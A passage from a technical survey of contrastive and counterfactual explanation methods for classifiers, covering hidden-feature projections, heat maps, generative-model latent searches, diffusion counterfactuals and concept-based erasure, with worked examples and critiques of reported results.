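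When the toy classifier chooses dentist over surgeon, $\delta$ is 0.45 for "oral", which supplied the whole margin of 3, and 0 for "clinic", which supplied none of it. Because the sigmoid is increasing, ranking words by $\delta$ for a fixed foil gives the same order as ranking them by the drop in margin, which is the erasure method of the previous section.

Rankings of foils are different, because the sigmoid flattens at both ends. Removing "clinic" lowers dentist's margin over accountant by 3 points, as much as removing "oral" lowers its margin over surgeon. Yet $\delta$ for accountant is only 0.03, because dentist still leads by 3.5 and remains the near-certain winner. A small $\delta$ can mean either that a word hardly matters to a contrast or that the two classes' scores are far apart with or without it.

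The projection does matter when all the classes are considered at once. Jacovi and colleagues project $h$ without masking anything and measure the change in the full set of probabilities with a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. In the toy case, keeping only what separates dentist from surgeon raises the accountant's probability from 0.1% to 11%, because the projection discards the medical evidence that had made accountant unlikely. The divergence is 0.51, compared with 0.03 when the foil is accountant. A large value means much of the evidence for the prediction lay outside the direction that separates the fact from the foil.

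### Contrastive heat maps

Many image classifiers keep a coarse spatial layout until just before the end. They divide the image into a grid of cells, compute a vector for each cell, and average these vectors to get $h$. A direction in $h$ can therefore be traced back to regions of the image without a second network. A class activation map scores each cell by the dot product of its vector with the weights of the predicted class, sets negative scores to zero, and lays the result over the image as a heat map.

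Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, argue that these maps do badly with similar species because they explain the wrong quantity. In their example, the blue grosbeak and the grandala both have blue bodies, so the body raises both scores and the two classes produce almost the same map. Finer-CAM replaces the weights $w_{\text{fact}}$ with $w_{\text{fact}} - \gamma w_{\text{foil}}$, which is the contrastive direction when $\gamma = 1$. The map then highlights the wings, whose colour differs between the species. In practice, Zhang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and average over the three most similar classes.

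They tested the maps by hiding the highest-scoring 5% of pixels and measuring how much further the probability of the correct class fell than that of the most similar class. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the gap was 0.174 for an ordinary map and 0.192 for the contrastive version. The improvement is modest, and the test favours the contrastive map because both compare two classes. On the usual measure, which follows only the predicted class, the methods hardly differed. Both maps use the same hidden features, so any improvement comes from explaining the difference between two class scores instead of a single score.

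### Editing hidden features

A heat map shows where the difference lies but not what would have to be different. Changing $h$ can show that, but there is still no map from $h$ back to an image. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) avoids needing one by taking features from a real photograph of the foil class. The method computes the grid of cell vectors for both images. It then tries replacing each cell of the original with each cell of the other image and keeps the replacement that most increases the foil's probability. It repeats this search until the prediction changes.

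On photographs of 200 bird species, with a grid of 49 cells, this took an average of 7.4 replacements for a randomly chosen foil species and 5.3 for one with similar attributes. When Goyal and colleagues used different photographs of the same foil species, the first cell replaced was the same 78% of the time, compared with 42% when they changed the species. The explanation therefore depends more on the foil species than on the photograph used to represent it.

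However, the edited grid does not correspond to any photograph. The accompanying pictures are composites made by pasting one region over another, and the method never checks how the classifier would label them. It can also make odd exchanges, such as replacing one bird's head with another's legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) describes a later version that requires the exchanged regions to match in meaning.

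Goyal and colleagues also used the explanations to teach 26 graduate students to tell pairs of species apart. Students who saw counterfactual explanations after their mistakes later scored 79%, compared with 74% for those who saw ordinary heat maps and 71% for those who learned only that they were wrong. The study was too small to settle whether counterfactual explanations teach better. Goyal and colleagues report a confidence level of 87% for the advantage over no explanation and only 51% for the advantage over heat maps.

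Kenny and Keane (2020), in *On Generating Plausible Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations for Deep Learning*, edited $h$ and used a generative model to draw the result. They took the idea from psychology. When people hear that a man died in a car crash after taking an unusual route home, they tend to say that he might have lived if he had taken his normal one. Their method, PIECE, looks for coordinates of $h$ whose values would be unusual for the foil class (probability below 5%). If resetting such a coordinate would favour the foil, PIECE gives it the value expected for that class. It then searches the images that a generative network can produce for one whose hidden vector is close to the edited one.

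Kenny and Keane estimate which feature values are normal for the foil class from the images that the classifier assigns to it, correctly or not, because they want to describe what the classifier has learned. On 163 handwritten digits, the hidden vectors of PIECE's counterfactuals were an average of 0.41 from the nearest training example, compared with about 1 for four other methods. Two of those methods used the same generative network to draw their images, so the network alone can't explain the improvement. The stopping rule may explain some of it, because those two methods stop as soon as the prediction changes, while PIECE resets every unusual feature that counts against the foil and so moves further into the foil class.

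### Reflecting across the boundary

Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*, criticise methods that rely on separate encoders and generative models for neglecting the boundaries in the classifier's own feature space. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the final layer's weights to decide where in the hidden space the counterfactual should lie, and only then draws it. It treats the boundary between two classes as a mirror and moves $h$ straight towards its reflection:

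$$h_k = h - 2k\, \frac{u \cdot h + b}{u \cdot u}\, u.$$

Here $b$ is the difference between the constants that the final layer adds to the two scores (the toy classifier has none), and $k$ runs from 0 to 1. At $k = \tfrac{1}{2}$ the point lies on the boundary, where the classes tie. At $k = 1$ it is the mirror image of $h$, and the foil leads by as much as the fact did at $h$. The formula printed in the paper divides by the length of $u$ once instead of twice, so it reaches the boundary at $k = \tfrac{1}{2}$ only if that length is one.

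When $b$ is zero, the vector subtracted from $h$ is $2k$ times the projection $C(h)$. Mirror-CFE therefore removes and then reverses the component that Jacovi and colleagues keep. For dentist over surgeon, the toy text moves from $(1.5, 1, 0)$ to $(1.5, 0, 0)$, where both classes score 3, and then to $(1.5, -1, 0)$, where surgeon leads by 4 to 1. This is the shortest route across the boundary, and finding it takes no search. But no text in the toy vocabulary has a negative second coordinate, so no point beyond the boundary corresponds to a real input.

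With more than two classes, a third class may score highest at some point on the way from fact to foil. Chowdhury and colleagues then start from the simple reflection and search numerically for a point where the fact and foil have swapped scores and the other scores are unchanged.

To turn $h_k$ into an image, they train a decoder while leaving the classifier unchanged. The training penalises the decoder if a second network can tell its images from real ones, or if the classifier's hidden vector and probabilities for the drawn image differ from those at $h_k$. It also requires the decoder to reconstruct real images from their hidden vectors. (For larger images, the decoder needs extra detail from the classifier's earlier layers.)

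Chowdhury and colleagues found that adding the usual penalty on the pixel distance between the counterfactual and the original led the decoder to return the original with imperceptible noise that changed the class. They replaced this penalty with a rule that ties distances between images to distances in the hidden space. If $h_k$ is twice as far from the hidden vector of a real foil image as from that of the original, the decoded image should also be roughly twice as far from the foil image as from the original.

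They then checked for adversarial examples by blurring each counterfactual and running the classifier again. Blurring should usually remove imperceptible noise but preserve a visible change of shape. The table gives the share of counterfactuals that the classifier assigned to the target class before and after blurring, with Mirror-CFE at the full reflection. C3LT and ExpGAN use generative models. CEM is the Contrastive Explanations Method from the previous section, and PGD is a standard attack for producing adversarial examples.

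| Method | Digits, before | Digits, after | Blood cells, before | Blood cells, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror-CFE | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| C3LT | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ExpGAN | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| PGD | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| CEM | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

On the digits, Mirror-CFE clearly did better than C3LT and ExpGAN. The comparison with REVISE and CEM is much less informative. Both methods search for an input that changes the prediction, so a validity of 2% or 3% suggests a problem with how Chowdhury and colleagues ran or scored them. In Kenny and Keane's test, also on handwritten digits, CEM failed to find a counterfactual for only 25 of the 163 images. Part of the gap may be because CEM was designed to accept any foil, whereas Chowdhury and colleagues counted only one target class. That would not explain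 the result for REVISE, which aims at a chosen class.

The blur test is also unreliable. On the blood-cell images, even the plain attacks remained 99% valid after blurring, so Mirror-CFE's score of 0.98 there is little evidence that its changes are meaningful. On the digits, the attacks remained valid after blurring more often than ExpGAN's counterfactuals did. Chowdhury and colleagues describe several of Mirror-CFE's earliest counterfactuals, those just past the boundary, as adversarial. These include the blood-cell example and two of the three clothing examples they show, although the earliest counterfactuals on both datasets scored 0.99 after blurring.

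In their one direct measurement of faithfulness to the model, the classifier's confidence in the drawn images differed from the confidence intended at $h_k$ by less than 3 percentage points on average. This confirms that the decoder does what its training rewarded, but it doesn't show that the visible changes caused the change in the classifier's confidence.

The method can still help diagnose errors. In one case, the classifier mistook a checked coat for a shirt. As $k$ increased towards "coat", the checks disappeared from the image, which suggests that the classifier associates checks with shirts. Many shirts in the dataset are checked, so a developer could test this by adding more checked coats to the training data. As published, Mirror-CFE works only with classifiers that average over a grid of cells to obtain $h$. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that this step is rare in transformers,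 a widely used type of network, which would need some other way to determine where to change the image.

### What the last layer cannot reveal

A method that starts from $h$ can't show how the earlier layers produced it. Suppose an early layer of the biography classifier uses the pronoun to decide whether "practice" means a medical practice or a legal one, and the network then discards the pronoun, leaving no trace of gender in $h$. Erasing gender from $h$ would not change the prediction, but replacing "she" with "he" in the text could.

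Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. When erasing a concept from $h$ has no effect, they conclude only that the final layer did not use it, because an earlier layer may have. In one of their experiments on sentence pairs, erasing the traces of negation gave inconclusive results, so they rewrote the sentences by hand. Their word-masking method avoids this limit because the altered text passes through the whole network. In this respect, changing the raw input tests the classifier more completely, even when the aim is to learn which features it computes.

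One response is to look for a contrastive direction in an earlier layer. *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting* (2025) describes a method that trains a new linear classifier to separate two classes using an intermediate layer's activations. It keeps the activations on the fact's side, gives more weight to those further from the boundary, and breaks them down into six components that people can inspect as images. However, the original network may never use the direction the new classifier finds, because a feature can distinguish two classes perfectly at one layer without influencing the layers that follow.

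The gradient of the score difference avoids this problem because it accounts for the later layers. Zhang and colleagues' formula uses this gradient and can also be applied at earlier layers. But the network is no longer linear before the final layer, so the gradient describes only the effect of small changes around the current input.

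## The case for searching the latent space of a generative model

An image made of random pixels almost always looks like static. Real photographs, digits and X-rays occupy a tiny part of pixel space, and most small changes to one of them produce an image no camera would record. Researchers who favour generative models conclude that the search for a counterfactual should cover only inputs that could occur, since those are the inputs the classifier will receive.

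Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024), in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, assume that real data lie close to a curved surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. They argue that training does not teach the classifier how to behave away from this surface, so its gradient in directions leading off the surface is largely arbitrary. A search over pixels follows that gradient and leaves the surface.

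### Encode, search, decode

REVISE, the method that produced the realistic seven in the first section, comes from Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*. They wanted to tell people refused credit what to change. Besides the classifier, REVISE usually needs a variational autoencoder (VAE), an autoencoder whose latent coordinates follow a simple random distribution. It works as follows:

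1. The encoder turns the applicant's record $x$ into a latent vector $z$.
2. The decoder turns $z$ back into a record $g(z)$, and the classifier scores that record.
3. The method traces the gradient of the usual total, loss plus distance penalty, back through the classifier and the decoder, and moves $z$ a small step downhill.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the prediction flips. The last decoded record is the counterfactual, and its differences from the original are the advice.

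Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE, their latent-space search, on credit card clients whom a classifier expected to default. For one client, an earlier method that works directly on the inputs recommended raising the latest payment from 80 to 6,010, which they considered unrealistic. REVISE spread smaller changes over seven features. But when the classifier was a neural network, REVISE cut the client's latest payment to zero and gave a most recent bill of 2,060 and a largest bill over the past six months of 1,549, which is impossible. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge the contradiction and suggest that searching over the inputs with explicit constraints could avoid it.

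*Latent-CF* (Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues, 2020) simplifies the method. It uses a plain autoencoder, drops the distance penalty, and stops when the classifier's probability for the foil is close to a chosen value, usually one half. When turning handwritten fours into nines and nines into fours, it changed 30% of the pixels, compared with 97% for plain gradient descent on pixels and 47% for a version with Wachter and colleagues' weighted distance. A more elaborate pixel search, which used an autoencoder only as a guide, changed 16% but took five times as long as Latent-CF.

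The appeal is clearer in their loan data. One applicant earned \$51,000, had a credit score of 589 and wanted to borrow \$22,000. To bring the predicted risk of default down to about half, the search over inputs raised the income to \$79,500, while Latent-CF raised it only to \$52,300. Both raised the credit score to about 655 and cut the loan to about \$13,000. Oddly, Latent-CF also raised the interest rate from 9.2% to 11.3%, whereas the search over inputs lowered it.

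Latent-CF's counterfactuals scored best on the loan data for resemblance to real cases. But the measure treats each feature separately, so it would not detect a contradiction like the one between the two bills.

### Mixed data and fixed features

Tables often mix amounts, counts and categories, and some columns describe things a person can't change. C-CHVAE, the method from Pawelczyk and colleagues that samples around the encoded applicant, handles both problems in the decoder. The decoder uses a different probability model for each type of column, so it generates valid categories and can keep amounts positive. It also receives the fixed features, such as age, as extra inputs and generates only the others. Because C-CHVAE needs only the classifier's predictions, it works with decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

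Pawelczyk and colleagues illustrate the aim with an invented 22-year-old without a degree whom a bank has refused credit. Reducing credit card debt from \$5,000 to \$3,500 and raising savings from \$200 to \$600 is a plausible route to approval, but quadrupling a monthly income of \$2,500 is not. They measure the difficulty of a change by how many percentiles a person must move within the population. But in their experiments on real data, the counterfactuals closest to the data tended to be harder to reach by this measure. A typical successful applicant can be far from someone who was only just refused.

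A generative model that has learned what usually happens may still produce something impossible. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) therefore adds written rules to the training of a VAE that produces counterfactuals directly. For example, age must not fall, and anyone who gains a qualification must also get older. The training also penalises counterfactuals that break causal patterns estimated from the data. A similar rule could have prevented REVISE's impossible bills.

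### Asking "why not B?"

For images, Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, use a generator to answer a question about a named foil. They first find the latent vector $z_0$ whose decoded image best matches the original, and add back whatever detail the generator missed. They then solve

$$\min_z \|z - z_0\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_{\text{fact}} = p_{\text{foil}} > p_k \;\text{ for every other class } k,$$

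where the $p$'s are the classifier's probabilities for the decoded image with that detail restored. The result is an image on the boundary between fact and foil, and the explanation is its difference from the original. For a handwritten four, the answer to "why not a nine?" is the open gap at the top.

Without the condition on the other classes, the search often found an image for which fact and foil were equally likely but a third class was more likely than either. An explanation of why a six is not a five could then contain parts of another digit.

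### How the generator changes the explanation

A search through a generator uses the same classifier gradient as a search over pixels, but the generator changes its direction. Let $\nabla f$ be the gradient of the foil's score with respect to the input, and let $J$ be the decoder's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each input feature changes with each latent coordinate. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the latent coordinates is $J^\top \nabla f$. A step of size $\eta$ therefore moves them by

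$$\Delta z = \eta\, J^\top \nabla f,$$

and the decoder turns this into a change in the input of approximately

$$\Delta x \approx J\,\Delta z = \eta\, J J^\top \nabla f.$$

A gradient step on raw inputs changes the input by $\eta \nabla f$. A small step in latent space changes it by approximately $\eta JJ^\top \nabla f$, where $J$ is the generator's Jacobian. *Diffeomorphic Optimization* (2026) proves that the error in this approximation shrinks with the square of the step size. The generator affects a small step only through $JJ^\top$, which depends on the data the generator learned from and not on the classifier.

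In this example, a generator with one latent coordinate produces two input features. Increasing that coordinate by 1 raises the first feature by 1 and the second by 0.05, so $J$ is the column $(1, 0.05)$. The table compares a step of size one over raw inputs with a step through the generator for three classifiers.

| Input gradient | Step over raw inputs | Step through the generator |
|---|---|---|
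| (1, 10) | (1, 10) | (1.5, 0.075) |
| (0, 10) | (0, 10) | (0.5, 0.025) |
| (1, −10) | (1, −10) | (0.5, 0.025) |

In the first row, $J^\top \nabla f$ is $1 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 10 = 1.5$, and multiplying by $J$ gives $(1.5, 0.075)$. The classifier is ten times more sensitive to the second feature, yet the first changes 20 times as much and dominates the explanation. The second classifier does not depend on the first feature, and the third classifier's score rises as the second feature falls, but both receive the same step. Something similar may have happened to the loan applicant whose interest rate Latent-CF raised.

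With only one latent coordinate, the classifier determines only how far the search moves and whether it goes forwards or backwards. With more coordinates, the classifier has more influence, but the generator still weights some directions more heavily than others. Suppose a second generator has two features, each with its own latent coordinate, and a one-unit change in the coordinate changes the first feature by 4 and the second by 1. The search can now move in any direction, but $JJ^\top$ turns the gradient $(1, 10)$ into $(16, 10)$, which reverses the ranking of the two features. For a linear generator whose latent coordinates are independent with variance one, $JJ^\top$ is the covariance matrix of the outputs, so the search gives more weight to features that vary widely in the data.

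Measuring latent steps by the change they cause in the decoded input removes this weighting. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) describes such a method. In the simplest case, $J(J^\top J)^{-1}J^\top$ replaces $JJ^\top$ and keeps as much of the original gradient as the generator's outputs allow. The second generator would then leave $(1, 10)$ unchanged. The first would still move only along $(1, 0.05)$, because its output can't change in any other direction.

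### Staying on the surface

Dombrowski and colleagues derive the same matrix and treat it as the main advantage of the method, because it suppresses movement away from real data. They prefer to use a normalising flow as the generator. This is a network that is invertible by design and has as many latent coordinates as the input has features, so encoding loses no information. They prove that if a flow is well trained and the data lie close enough to the surface, the part of $JJ^\top$ that leads off the surface becomes negligible. Flows need a lot of memory for large images, so they also use autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The proof for these two also assumes that the generator can produce all the real data.

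They checked the theory on points along a spiral in three dimensions, where they could calculate how far each counterfactual was from the spiral. Across 1,000 successful searches of each kind, the median distance was 2.34 when the search used the input coordinates and 0.01 when it used the flow's coordinates.

On real images, they passed the counterfactuals to a second, simpler classifier that was not used in the search. It assigned them to the foil class far more often than it did the results of the pixel search. They also compared their method with REVISE, which differs mainly in penalising distance from the original image. A strong penalty kept the counterfactual closer to the original but made the second classifier less likely to assign it to the foil class.

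This agreement shows that the changes are relevant to the class, but it is weaker evidence of faithfulness to the first classifier. If the first classifier relied on a flaw in its training data that the second had not learned, a counterfactual that accurately exposed the flaw should not change the second classifier's prediction.

Even a search through a generator's latent space can end in an adversarial example. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the usual measures of distance, which treat two images as close even when the tiny difference between them is meaningless to people. Its method, PCG, starts with a path through latent space from the original to a real image of the foil class. PCG shortens this path, measuring its length in the internal features of networks trained to resist adversarial examples,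 then moves the far end closer to the original while keeping it in the foil class.

On animal photographs, REVISE changed the prediction 98% of the time and PCG 95%. Zaher and colleagues also scored whether each counterfactual had moved to a region populated by real examples of the foil class. PCG averaged 0.74, while REVISE averaged −0.48, which means that most of its successes probably did not look like the foil. The score favours PCG somewhat, because it uses the same kind of robust features that PCG optimises. (REVISE's 98% also adds to the doubts about the 2% validity that Chowdhury and colleagues reported for it on digits.)

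### Diffusion models

Since about 2022, much of the work on images has moved to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and can generate new images from pure noise. The usual way to obtain a counterfactual from one, described in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), is to add some noise to the original image and then remove it step by step, using the classifier's gradient to push each step towards the foil. The noise erases detail, which the diffusion model replaces with realistic detail. Many of these models work on full-size noisy images instead of short lists of coordinates, but the reason for using them is the same.

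*FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces how the methods developed. DiME was the first to guide denoising with the classifier's gradient. It was slow because the classifier needs clean images, so DiME had to fully denoise the image before calculating each gradient. ACE starts from an adversarial attack and uses the diffusion model to turn it into a meaningful change. FastDiME replaces DiME's repeated denoising with a quick estimate of the clean image, and RCSB restricts changes to selected regions.

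*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) moved the process into the compressed latent space of an autoencoder. *MaskDiME* (2026) returned to full-size images and added masks that limit which parts of the image can change. These masks are recalculated from the classifier's gradient as the search proceeds. The more recent *CLEAR* (2026) also tries to keep the rest of the image unchanged, but uses a flow model in latent space.

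FiRe adds a fixed amount of noise to the image and keeps the noise at that level throughout the search. A separate network predicts a clean image from the noisy one in a single step, and the classifier's gradient passes back through this network to adjust the noisy image. Masks confine the changes to the region where the classifier is most sensitive, and everything outside that region comes from the original image. The search stops when the foil's probability reaches 85%.

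The table shows Zeng and colleagues' results for adding or removing a smile in photographs of faces. FID measures how much the statistics of the generated images differ from those of real ones, so a lower FID means more realistic images.

| Method | FID | Other facial attributes changed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 2.63 | 97.0% |
| ACE | 3.21 | 1.56 | 95.0% |
| Latent diffusion | 13.6 | 2.44 | not reported |
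| RCSB | 3.04 | 1.22 | 98.9% |
| MaskDiME | 2.51 | 1.41 | 99.4% |
| FiRe | 1.98 | 1.22 | 99.9% |

FiRe is also about three times as fast as MaskDiME, producing 1,000 counterfactuals in just over six minutes in a test on smaller images, but it first needs hours of training for each dataset. Its lead in realism is smaller than on standard FID when the metric is adjusted to reduce the influence of unchanged regions, with scores of 17.9 for FiRe and 18.1 for MaskDiME.

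The masks account for most of the improvement over a plain version of FiRe. Adding them lowered the FID from 19.1 to 4.0 and the number of changes to other attributes from 2.95 to 1.44. The masks improve faithfulness to the input and limit the generator's influence to the region inside the mask. Within that region, the gradient still passes through the generator's Jacobian, so the generator affects which changes appear. Neither realism nor the number of changed attributes shows whether the classifier relies on the features that changed.

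Some methods use more than a generator. Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, criticise an earlier method for taking guidance from a second classifier trained to resist adversarial examples, because observers may attribute what that classifier has learned to the target classifier. The same criticism applies to PCG. Their own method uses a heat map to choose the region to edit, then applies the target classifier's gradient inside it. In their example, an Egyptian cat would need longer, fluffier fur to count as a Persian. But the diffusion model also receives the name of the foil class as text, so it may add fluffy fur because it has learned that Persian cats have it, whether or not the classifier uses fur.

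### Does the counterfactual describe the classifier or the generator?

Critics of these methods, such as Altmeyer and colleagues, object that the explanation may describe the generator rather than the classifier. Defenders can reply that a valid counterfactual still changes the real classifier's decision, which anyone can confirm by running the classifier on the decoded input.

The reply shows that the changes together are enough to change the decision, but not that each of them contributed. For example, the toy classifier with the gradient $(0, 10)$ ignores the first feature. If the foil's score has to rise by 1, the search through the one-coordinate generator changes the input by $(2, 0.1)$. This counterfactual is valid and may be realistic, but nearly all of the visible change is in the feature the classifier ignores. Restoring that feature to its original value would leave the new decision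 in place.

The extra change is misleading for someone auditing the classifier, but it may be useful to someone seeking advice. If the two features always move together in real life, $(2, 0.1)$ describes what a successful applicant would look like.

Feghahati and colleagues tested whether their explanations came only from the generator. They trained a digit classifier without any eights, then gradually added some, saving versions that recognised 0%, 30%, 60% and 99% of eights. They used the same generator to explain why each version did not classify a digit as an eight. As the classifier improved, the explanations looked more like the strokes needed to make an eight, so the classifier must have influenced them. The test can't show how much of each explanation still came from the generator.

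Changing one feature by hand gives more direct evidence. Feghahati and colleagues trained a network to sort faces by sex and hair colour, and CDeepEx's explanations of the network's hair-colour decisions focused on the eyes. When they lightened a dark-haired woman's eyes and changed nothing else in the photograph, the network's probability for "blonde" rose, as the explanation implied. They conclude that the network had learned eye colour instead of hair colour. But the probability rose by only a few percentage points and the prediction stayed the same, so the edit shows only that eye colour had some influence.

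Comparing classifiers is a safer use of a generator, because the same generator can be used for both. Feghahati and colleagues asked two clothing classifiers, each 92% accurate, why a pair of trousers was not a coat. One classifier's explanation added a single sleeve and the other's added two. The generator can't be the only source of that difference. But neither explanation will include a feature the generator can't produce, even if both classifiers rely on it.

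## The case for explaining with concepts

Feghahati and colleagues explained their clothing classifiers' decisions with pictures, so a person had to notice the added sleeves. Supporters of concept-based explanation want the method itself to output the word "sleeve". People ask about beards and stripes, not pixels or latent coordinates, so these supporters think an explanation should consist of properties people recognise.

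Named concepts also make explanations easier to check. A dermatologist can judge whether an irregular border is a good reason to suspect melanoma, and a developer can count how often a network relies on the same property across thousands of images. But a name may not match what the network has learned.

### Adding attributes instead of pixels

Colour photographs have no pixel value that means "nothing", so Luss and colleagues adapt the original Contrastive Explanations Method to them by changing what counts as an addition. Their method, CEM-MAF, uses attribute functions $a_1, \dots, a_k$, each of which returns a higher number when an image shows more of some property. Adding something to an image means raising at least one of these numbers without lowering any others.

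For celebrity photographs, the attribute functions are 11 small networks, each trained on labelled photographs to detect one attribute, such as bangs or heavy makeup. The skin lesion images had no such labels, so Luss and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder that encourages its latent coordinates to vary independently, and chose ten coordinates that corresponded to size, roundness, darkness and how well defined the border is.

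To find a pertinent negative for an image $x_0$ with predicted class $t$, CEM-MAF searches the latent space of a generative model with decoder $D$. It starts from the image's latent vector $z_0$ and solves

$$\begin{aligned}\min_z \;& \gamma \sum_i \max\{a_i(x_0) - a_i(D(z)),\, 0\} + \beta \sum_i |a_i(D(z))| \\ & - c \min\Big\{\max_{j \neq t} s_j(D(z)) - s_t(D(z)),\, \kappa\Big\} \\ & + \eta \|x_0 - D(z)\|_2^2 + \nu \|z_0 - z\|_2^2 .\end{aligned}$$

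The first term penalises any attribute that falls below its original level. The second penalises the total amount of the attributes, which discourages raising many of them. The third is the original method's reward for changing the class, with $s$ and $\kappa$ as before. The last two keep the new image close to the original in pixels and in latent coordinates. As in the original method, the user can't choose the foil.

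The resulting explanations are short. One lesion would be classified as a harmless mole instead of a melanoma if it were rounder, and a man's face would be classified as a woman's if it had makeup. For a picture of trousers, the original method found no reasonably sparse addition that changed the class, but CEM-MAF turned them into a coat by adding sleeves and filling the gap between the legs.

In one example, CEM-MAF broke the rule against removing anything when it turned a woman's face into one the classifier labelled male by giving her hair a single colour and removing her bangs. Luss and colleagues explain that the rule is only a penalty, so the search can violate it. In fact, their reported settings for faces cancel the penalty. If an attribute falls from $a_i(x_0)$ to a lower level $a$, the first two terms add up to $\gamma(a_i(x_0) - a) + \beta a$. With $\gamma$ and $\beta$ both set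 to 100, this equals $100\,a_i(x_0)$ whatever the value of $a$, so removing the bangs did not increase these terms.

For pertinent positives, CEM-MAF searches over superpixels instead of latent coordinates. Each image had 200. The table compares its results with those of LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one prediction, and Grad-CAM, a heat-map method.

| Images | Method | Superpixels used | Class kept |
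|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | CEM-MAF | 25.8 | 100% |
| Skin lesions | LIME | 79.3 | 98.9% |
| Skin lesions | Grad-CAM | 174 | 97.4% |
| Faces | CEM-MAF | 11.1 | 100% |
| Faces | LIME | 66.0 | 56.8% |
| Faces | Grad-CAM | 32.0 | 32.6% |

CEM-MAF scores 100% by construction, because it keeps adding superpixels until the classifier predicts the original class. LIME and Grad-CAM rank regions by importance and do not look for a minimal sufficient set, so the comparison favours CEM-MAF on both measures. The comparison also provides little evidence about concepts, since these explanations consist of image patches. Better evidence for the named attributes comes from a survey in which people rated them slightly more useful than the highlighted regions.

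### Finding a concept inside the classifier

CEM-MAF's attribute functions are applied to a finished image and are separate from the classifier. Another approach is to look for the concept in the classifier's activations. A concept activation vector, introduced in 2018, is a direction that separates the activations for images with a concept, such as stripes, from those for images without it.

Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2021), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, combined these vectors with counterfactuals to explain a classifier's mistakes. When they trained classifiers on data with a misleading correlation, their method needed only a single misclassified image to identify the correlation as the cause of the error. They also applied the method to two medical problems, where clinicians confirmed its findings about the classifiers' biases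 and mistakes.

Learning such vectors requires example images for every concept. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by using CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, which represents text and images in the same space. They insert a concept's name into dozens of phrases such as "a photo of a ...", pass the phrases through CLIP's text encoder and average the results to get the concept's vector. To use this vector with a different image classifier, they learn one linear map from the classifier's hidden space to CLIP's and another map back.

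### Minimal sets of concepts

Canizales and colleagues use these vectors to adapt the formal definitions described earlier for raw inputs. Let $h$ be the hidden vector of an image, $F$ the part of the classifier that turns $h$ into a prediction, and $k$ the predicted class. A list $b$ contains a 1 for every concept to keep and a 0 for every concept to erase. A set of concepts $X$ is sufficient if the prediction survives whatever happens to the other concepts:

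$$\text{for every } b: \quad \text{if } b_j = 1 \text{ for all } j \in X, \text{ then } F(\text{erase}(h, b)) = k.$$

It is contrastive if erasing some or all of its members can change the prediction:

$$\text{for some } b: \quad b_j = 1 \text{ for all } j \notin X, \text{ and } F(\text{erase}(h, b)) \neq k.$$

As with raw inputs, sufficient and contrastive sets must both be minimal, and any other class can serve as the foil. Suppose a network predicts "deer" as long as its representation contains either antlers or forest. Either concept alone is then sufficient, while the only contrastive set contains both.

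Checking the first definition directly is infeasible, because with 300 concepts and ten of them in $X$, there are about $2^{290}$ ways to keep or erase the rest. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the classifier is monotonic, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original class. Each check then takes only one run of the classifier. $X$ is sufficient if the prediction stays the same when every other concept is erased, and contrastive if erasing all of $X$ changes the prediction.

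The assumption fails when an image contains evidence against its own predicted class. In a photograph of a deer beside a lorry, restoring "wheels" could change the prediction to "truck". Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption by taking sufficient sets they had already found and adding up to ten random concepts, one at a time. The sets remained sufficient in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the network and the class, so the lower results fall well short of the formal definition of sufficiency.

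Contrastive sets depend less on monotonicity. If erasing only part of a set changes the prediction, that part is itself a smaller contrastive set. So the quick check gives the right answer for minimal sets even without monotonicity, as Canizales and colleagues prove. However, two of their three search algorithms test minimality by dropping one concept at a time, without trying every subset. When monotonicity fails, erasing the sets these algorithms return still changes the prediction, but the sets may include unnecessary concepts.

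### Three ways to erase a concept

Everything so far depends on being able to erase a concept. Ideally, erasure would reduce one concept's strength to zero and leave all the others unchanged. Canizales and colleagues compare three methods that approximate this.

Their own method, orthogonal erasure, makes the smallest change to $h$ that sets its dot product with each erased concept to zero and preserves its dot products with the rest. If the columns of $C$ are the concept vectors and $t$ lists the desired dot products, the result is

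$$r = h - C\,(C^\top C)^{+}\,(C^\top h - t),$$

where $^{+}$ denotes the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that exists even when some concept vectors are redundant. Suppose the vector for "water" is $(1, 0)$, the vector for "boat" is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the image's vector is $(1, 1)$. The dot products are 1 for water and 1.4 for boat. Simply removing the water component would leave $(0, 1)$ and reduce boat to 0.8. Orthogonal erasure gives $(0, 1.75)$, which keeps boat at 1.4 but moves further from the original.

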